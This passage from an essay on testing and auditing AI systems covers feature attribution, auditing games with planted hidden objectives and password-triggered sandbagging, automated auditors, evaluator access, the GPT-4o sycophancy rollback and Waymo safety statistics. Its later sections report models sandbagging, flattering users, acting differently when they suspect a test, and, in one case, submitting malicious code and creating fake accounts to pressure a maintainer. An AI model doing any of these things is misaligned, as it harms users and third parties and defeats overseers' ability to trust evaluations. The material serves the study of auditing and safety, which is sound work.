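The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the altered versions. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. If the user knows the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and the scores are reliable.

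The theorem concerns the worst case, so ordinary models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used feature-attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it would affect the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only a model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

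Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To learn what happens when a customer switches to English, a tester can translate the customer's message and send it. To check whether any small change to a numerical feature matters, the tester can try random values. If at least 10% of the possible values would reveal an effect, 22 queries have a 90% chance of finding it. But the tester can only know such a minimum by assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change, because otherwise the effect could be confined to a tiny range. The number of queries needed also rises exponentially with the number of features. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000.

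*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring each feature separately fails.

### Finding groups of words that act together

In a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" together make the review positive, but methods that score each word separately give each of them credit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of ProxySPEX, was designed to find groups of words that act together like this in long inputs. Both methods blank out different sets of words, record how a numerical score changes and use the results to estimate interactions.

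A 100-word review contains about 79 million groups of up to five words, too many to check separately. SPEX chooses which words to blank out so that each calculation gives the sum of many interactions. If only a few interactions are large, many of these sums contain just one of them. To identify the words in that interaction, SPEX repeats the queries with certain words switched between shown and blank. The sum changes sign if an odd number of the switched words belong to the interaction, so the pattern of sign changes across repetitions reveals which words they are. Error-correcting codes recover a message from a noisy channel in much the same way.

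With the settings Kang and colleagues used, the number of queries for n words is about

3 × 2^8 × 5 × log₂ n.

This comes to roughly 25,000 queries for a 100-word input and 38,000 for a 1,000-word input, or about 50% more queries for ten times the length. ProxySPEX, developed by Butler and colleagues, needs fewer queries because it also assumes that large interactions contain smaller important ones. In simulations, it performed worse when that assumption was false.

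Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the famous original puzzle. A tester could check this by describing the same situation without those words.

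Testers can use SPEX to form hypotheses for experiments, but only about the words in the prompt under study. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if the output depends on many interactions among those words instead of a few. Testers also need a numerical score for each query, which some commercial chatbots do not provide.

### How far one correct answer generalises

Newer models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this error in 8% of wrong answers from 18 recent models. Their benchmark has 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four that share a task but differ in details. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these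 answers to estimate its chance of getting a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each question.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right 86% of the time. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, that figure would be only 61%. It is higher because failures cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got a question right on all four tries 97.5% of the time, almost as often as on a single try, so it mostly failed the same questions every time. Repeating a question it had answered correctly would have revealed very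 little, but changing the details could expose a failure.

The researchers had not expected the changes that caused failures to matter. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Something about that variant made it harder, but the researchers had not identified it as a factor.

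Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which gives some evidence about where errors arise. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for all 16 tries fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. As with Donders's response times, the comparison suggests separate stages, in which extra reasoning corrects slips in a procedure but does little if the model has misread the picture. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score, however, barely changed with the amount of reasoning.

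The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than those of the best models. However, they had one try each and did not see the variants, so their consistency was not measured.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that applying one explanation method at a time cannot show how a system works as a whole. They say such methods may explain a particular decision but cannot be used to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests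 had not revealed this weakness. An attribution method could have highlighted the label, but not explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found internal units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

Kästner and Crook therefore recommend mechanistic interpretability, which investigates a network's internal parts and how they work together, much as biologists study an organism. They describe how Chris Olah and colleagues traced a group of units in an image classifier that detect curves. The researchers then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it responded to images very similarly to the original.

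The CLIP example is good evidence that internal findings can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of. It is weaker evidence that behaviour cannot reveal the problem, since anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have discovered it without examining the model's internals. Kästner and Crook's objection is also to using methods in isolation, and a coordinated series of behavioural experiments that set out rival hypotheses and tried to refute them would answer much of it. Olah and colleagues used such experiments themselves when they showed their units artificial curves with different colours and fills, to check that the units detected curves in general and not particular curved objects.

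In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people can understand AI systems well enough for many purposes without examining their internal workings. People come to understand and trust one another by asking for reasons, posing hypothetical questions and pointing out contradictions, even though nobody can inspect the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Chater suggests approaching AI systems in the same way, and continuing after their release.

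He accepts that a model's explanation of its answer may not reliably reflect how it produced that answer. But he replies that people also invent plausible reasons for their choices without realising it, and that others cope by checking those reasons. He also concedes that a system could pass every check while trying to deceive its questioners, and that studying internal mechanisms matters a great deal for safety.

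Chater's comparison is weakest where people rely on what they already know about other people. Someone who can follow a complicated argument can almost certainly count the mugs in a picture, so we can learn a lot about what they can do from a short conversation. The same inference is unsafe for AI models. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

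Checking consistency only by repeating questions can make a model's answers seem more reliable than they are. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that a model called Scout gives the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, but contradicts itself on about 21% of personality items with opposite meanings.

Cross-examination is more informative when the tester checks the answers by experiment. After the shop's chatbot promises a forbidden refund to a customer writing in French, a tester can ask whether it would have done the same for the same message in English, then send the English version many times in new conversations. If the chatbot said it would have refused but promises the refund just as often in English, its account of its own behaviour was wrong. The tester can show this without knowing whether the cause was deception or an invented explanation.

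## Hidden behaviours planted as a test of auditors, and what inside access adds

Researchers evaluate methods of auditing AI models by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, giving it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and counting how often the auditors miss it. If a tester finds three faults in the shop's chatbot, nobody can say how good the search was, because the chatbot might have three faults or thirty. But if a colleague had secretly planted ten faults and the tester found six, we could estimate that the tester misses about 40% of faults like those.

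### Games between human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). This shows that people can find a hidden objective, but with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag one.

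*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, so that the tester underestimates what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

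| Stage | Time allowed | Methods allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying prompts, examining activations | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, and calling every model a sandbagger would give two. The sandbaggers' wrong answers resembled those of a model that really was less capable, while the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. Black-box methods mostly worked in an earlier trial, when the first team made only a token effort to mislead the auditors, but the auditors still missed one sandbagger.

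White-box access gave mixed evidence. The auditors used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging on many of the tests, but also raised false alarms about harmless models that behaved oddly. The auditors found the probes' results hard to interpret and relied too heavily on the transcripts.

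Training the models worked better. After the auditors trained a sandbagger on one correct answer to a question from the test, it performed at its full ability. The example had to come from the test on which the model was underperforming. However, some of the harmless models also improved after this training, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because the training reveals the ability either way.

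### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat the same test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four differently trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, making 56 models in all. The behaviours ranged from flattering every user to subtly favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. All the models rarely admitted to their behaviour when asked.

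The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each investigation, it questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and set of tools, or 896 per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
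|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The model continues varied pieces of plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes messages as if it were the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The tester fixes the first words of the reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

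For the three best tools, a second language model wrote and ran a wide range of prompts and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts for those tools itself, its success rate was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone, so the gain came largely from trying more varied prompts.

The five white-box tools made almost no difference on average, but their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. In the group of models easiest to audit, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They barely changed it in a second group, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the other two. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

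The best black-box result came from having the model continue plain text. This succeeded more than 80% of the time in two of the four groups, probably because their training material resembled the text that this tool produces, but it helped much less in the other two. The three best tools also require control over the exact text the model receives, and a customer on the shop's website can't choose the first words of the chatbot's reply.

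### Repeating a search compared with changing it

The misses were concentrated in certain behaviours, so repeating an investigation helps less than the average success rate of 35.5% suggests. Five investigations would find a behaviour 89% of the time only if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success. Using chat alone, the auditor identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the concern for animal welfare only 37 times and the tendency to agree 41 times. An auditor who has already used chat may therefore learn more from Petri than from more chat, even though Petri's average is lower.

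One planted behaviour was triggered by the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. However, when a tool had the model write messages as the user, the model wrote as users who said they worked for that company. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 investigations of another. Training had left traces of the trigger in the text the model wrote, so the auditor did not have to guess it. A password used as a trigger might leave no such trace.

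White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users mentioned specific laws. The auditor identified this once in 16 investigations with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. Some of those features concerned regulation and government, so the auditor asked about those topics. But two of the black-box tools revealed the same behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations.

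### Evidence that the auditor failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the auditor's results. When they gave the auditor the plain-text tool without help in writing prompts, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of investigations. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, an important clue that the model cheated on programming tests. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

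Other tools misled the auditor. Models whose activations the researchers had altered to encourage honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time investigating those faults. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them.

These success rates therefore measure how well one particular auditor used a tool. A stronger model or an experienced person might get more from the same sparse autoencoder, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the help with writing prompts to matter less as agents improve. The results are better evidence that today's white-box tools are hard to use than that a network's activations contain little useful information.

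### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A behaviour that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely, which would make white-box tools less effective. However, Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without planning it in writing. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

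Both studies used the same base model. Researchers also had to think of every behaviour they planted, so neither study can measure how often auditors would miss one that nobody has imagined. The automated auditor knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, and the results of the sandbagging game suggest that false accusations could then be a serious problem.

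A known miss rate does help in interpreting an audit that finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and we know that an auditor finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If the auditor finds 22% of such behaviours, as in the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 8%. Both figures depend on natural behaviours being as easy to find as the planted ones, and the large differences among the four groups make that an unreliable assumption.

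### The arguments against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need access to much more than inputs and outputs. As far as they knew, outside auditors of the leading companies' private models had worked mainly with black-box access. The evidence is stronger for some of their arguments than for others.

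One argument for white-box access is that an AI system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual triggers. The experiments support this, since auditors using ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour in nearly two thirds of investigations. But the most effective remedy was a greater variety of inputs, not white-box access.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor cannot separately study the components of a system, such as a filter that checks a chatbot's replies. Experiments on single models cannot test this claim. Nushi and colleagues' study of photograph captions supports it, because the researchers needed each sub-model's output to find out which improvements would help.

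Black-box results can also mislead, because the auditor's choice of questions affects the findings and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying flaw. The sandbagging game is good evidence for this concern, since auditors who relied on transcripts accused the wrong models. The probes also misled them, so white-box access did not remove the problem.

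Another objection is that black-box explanations are often unreliable. Methods that change parts of an input may fail to identify what caused a decision, and a model's own explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments only partly support this objection. SHAP did badly, but so did Integrated Gradients, which requires white-box access.

Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests give developers little help with repairs. The tests provide examples of failures, which developers can mainly use to train the model, but this may leave the cause in place. The sandbagging game fits this argument, since training a model on one test restored its performance on that test, but training it on other tests did not.

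### What white-box access adds

A tester with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures, as Wu and Hilton did. A single backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for every part of the input. A black-box tester could only estimate them by changing each part in turn, which would take more than 150,000 queries for the image classifier that Aggarwal and colleagues studied. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box searches for failures are slower versions of gradient-based search.

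The advantage is smaller for text, because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches are competitive on language models, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective at causing failures. People and gradient searches also find different failures, because the searches often produce strings of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to try.

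A tester can also change a model's activations directly and look for internal states that lead to harmful output. Finding none gives more assurance than a search of inputs alone, because this method covers states the tester might not know how to reach with a prompt. But some harmful states found this way may not correspond to any real input. Changing activations can create a problem that was not there before, as with the false admissions from models altered to encourage honesty.

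Fine-tuning, or further training, can show whether a model has abilities that its developers suppressed but did not remove. This does not always require access to the model's weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

### Why looking inside does not prove absence

Casper and colleagues give an example of how white-box access might help to show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect more conversations and check them for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's expressed political views from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to those views.

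A simple classifier may miss information that the network represents in a more complicated form. A chatbot that understands "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact somewhere, so detecting it would not show whether the chatbot uses it to choose its answers. The auditor could investigate by altering the activations and watching the replies, but would again be testing only a sample of cases.

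An auditor who knew completely how a network works could draw much stronger conclusions, just as a tester who can rely on Torabi Dashti and Basin's assumptions can prove more from the same record. Researchers have analysed in detail how some networks perform simple tasks. However, Casper and colleagues call extending this analysis to large models an open challenge, and say that current methods for finding what a model represents are imperfect. An auditor who has the weights but cannot interpret them still has to rely largely on tests.

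### Information from outside the model

Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for information about how people built and use a system, including its training data, source code, documentation, methods, and the results of internal tests. An auditor can use this information to decide what to look for. If a company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group, for example, an auditor can test for the biases that group might introduce. The results of internal tests let an auditor concentrate on what the company has not tried.

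Auditors can also find problems at their source by examining training data. Researchers have found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets that others had overlooked. A tester who saw the effects of this material in a model's replies would struggle to trace them back to the data.

In the shop's case, an auditor who could see the search tool's documents might notice last year's refund policy in a few minutes, but might never find it from the language model's weights alone. With the router's rules, the auditor could write test messages for each sub-model. Seeing the documents and rules doesn't require white-box access to the language model, so for many faults in a composed system, documentation may be more useful to request.

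Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Auditors can also have partial (grey-box) access, for example to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words.

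### The access evaluators had in late 2026

By early 2026, some outside evaluators had more than black-box access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot that it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering.

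Access still varied between assessments. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

In September, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argued for going further. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use models internally long before releasing them, so an outside test of the final version can come too late. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For instance, testing the model alone would not show whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

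Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions.

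This leaves the public dependent on the evaluators' judgement. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

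OpenAI followed with a more limited programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the access, which may include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

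Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them, and whether training encourages this. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Its staff can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, review some internal tests, and request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

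OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

The agreements also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, although Apollo Research and Transluce can say how the redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's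 board.

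## Behaviour in testing compared with behaviour after release

Even an auditor working inside the company mostly examines a model before its public release. After release, users send it far more messages than testers did, including ones no tester chose. Some failures then become obvious within days, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

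OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

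Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test with a small number of real users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company went with the good results despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

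A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the trial's inputs came from real users and were already close to the deployment distribution. The oracle was the weak point, because OpenAI measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Similarly, if the shop judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction, giving forbidden refunds would raise the chatbot's score.

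OpenAI had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. For example, one change rewarded the model during training for replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes jointly weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Unlike the tests that vary one sub-model at a time, OpenAI's process evaluated the combined model, but it still missed the problem because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

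OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. Giving more weight to testers' unease could catch faults nobody has named yet, though it will delay some harmless updates. OpenAI accepted that its tests would not catch everything and that some problems would first appear in real use.

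### What 271 million driverless miles can support

Crashes are easier to count than flattery, so driverless cars offer better statistics on behaviour after release. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

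3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to rest on nearly a hundred deaths.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has now driven close to the first of those distances. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers. A count of 185 could easily vary by 15% by chance, but the reduction would still be between about 79% and 85%.

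The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of uncertainty than chance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, TechSpot reports. However, the study covers a different kind of crash (those serious enough for people to report to the police) and only the first 50 million miles or so. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because US companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains.

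There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where the cars operate. The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate from 2016, about three people would have died over 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold, and a single death would raise the 95% upper bound to 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Quartz (2026) cites a 94% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, but serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so that figure is weak evidence about deaths alone. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, whereas the human death rate covers every kind of road.

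An average over all miles can also hide a problem in unusual conditions. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there were no collisions. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway driving in California in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department said that similar incidents had happened in May.

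None of these events would appear in a count of injury crashes, just as sycophancy did not appear in OpenAI's scores. They also required a combination of a freeway, a closure, and workers or police directing traffic in an unusual way. Suppose one driverless mile in 10,000 passes through such a scene. Then only 27,100 of the 271 million miles do. If no crash occurred on those miles, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would still be one per 9,000 miles, 10,000 times weaker than the bound for all miles together. The real share is unknown, but Waymo had only recently added freeway driving. It used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

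The three cars near Burlingame also show why a fleet's miles are not independent tests. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo also changes its software over time, so results from early miles may not apply to the current version.

### When a model thinks the people are simulated

Unlike a car in a safety study, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. Models can sometimes detect that they are in a test, but in 2026 several were wrong about what was real.

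In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate does not apply to use by ordinary customers.

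AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. This mistaken belief cannot fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

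Anthropic had already disclosed four other incidents in which its models gained access to outsiders' computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. That result depends on the filter having detected internet access and Claude having recognised misconduct.

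The usual worry about test recognition is that a model will behave well because it thinks someone is watching. These cases suggest that a model may also behave badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. If so, a test could make it look more dangerous than it would be in use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, since the same reasoning accompanied attacks on real people.

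### Why recognising a test weakens the evidence

AISI later tested an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This figure does not show misconduct. The model was being evaluated, and noticing that it might be is different from acting on it. Under Anthropic's published guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. A model that follows this guidance could still consider in every case whether it is being tested.

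If a model usually suspects during testing that it might be in a test, the tester has little evidence about how it behaves without that suspicion. If 1,000 tests pass and the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 provide such evidence. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% for all 1,000 tests, but 7.5% for those 40. The 7.5% bound is the relevant one if the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use.

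If a model never fails in conversations it treats as tests and fails in 1% of all others, its test results can greatly understate its failure rate after release. If it treats 96% of test cases but only 10% of real conversations as tests, it fails 0.04% of the time in testing and 0.9% of the time in use, which is over 20 times as often. A run of 1,000 tests would have a 67% chance of showing no failures. Not treating a conversation as a test then works like any other trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. This can happen without deception. The shop's chatbot might behave this way because its training data contained careful replies to messages with obviously invented order numbers, and the tester uses such numbers.

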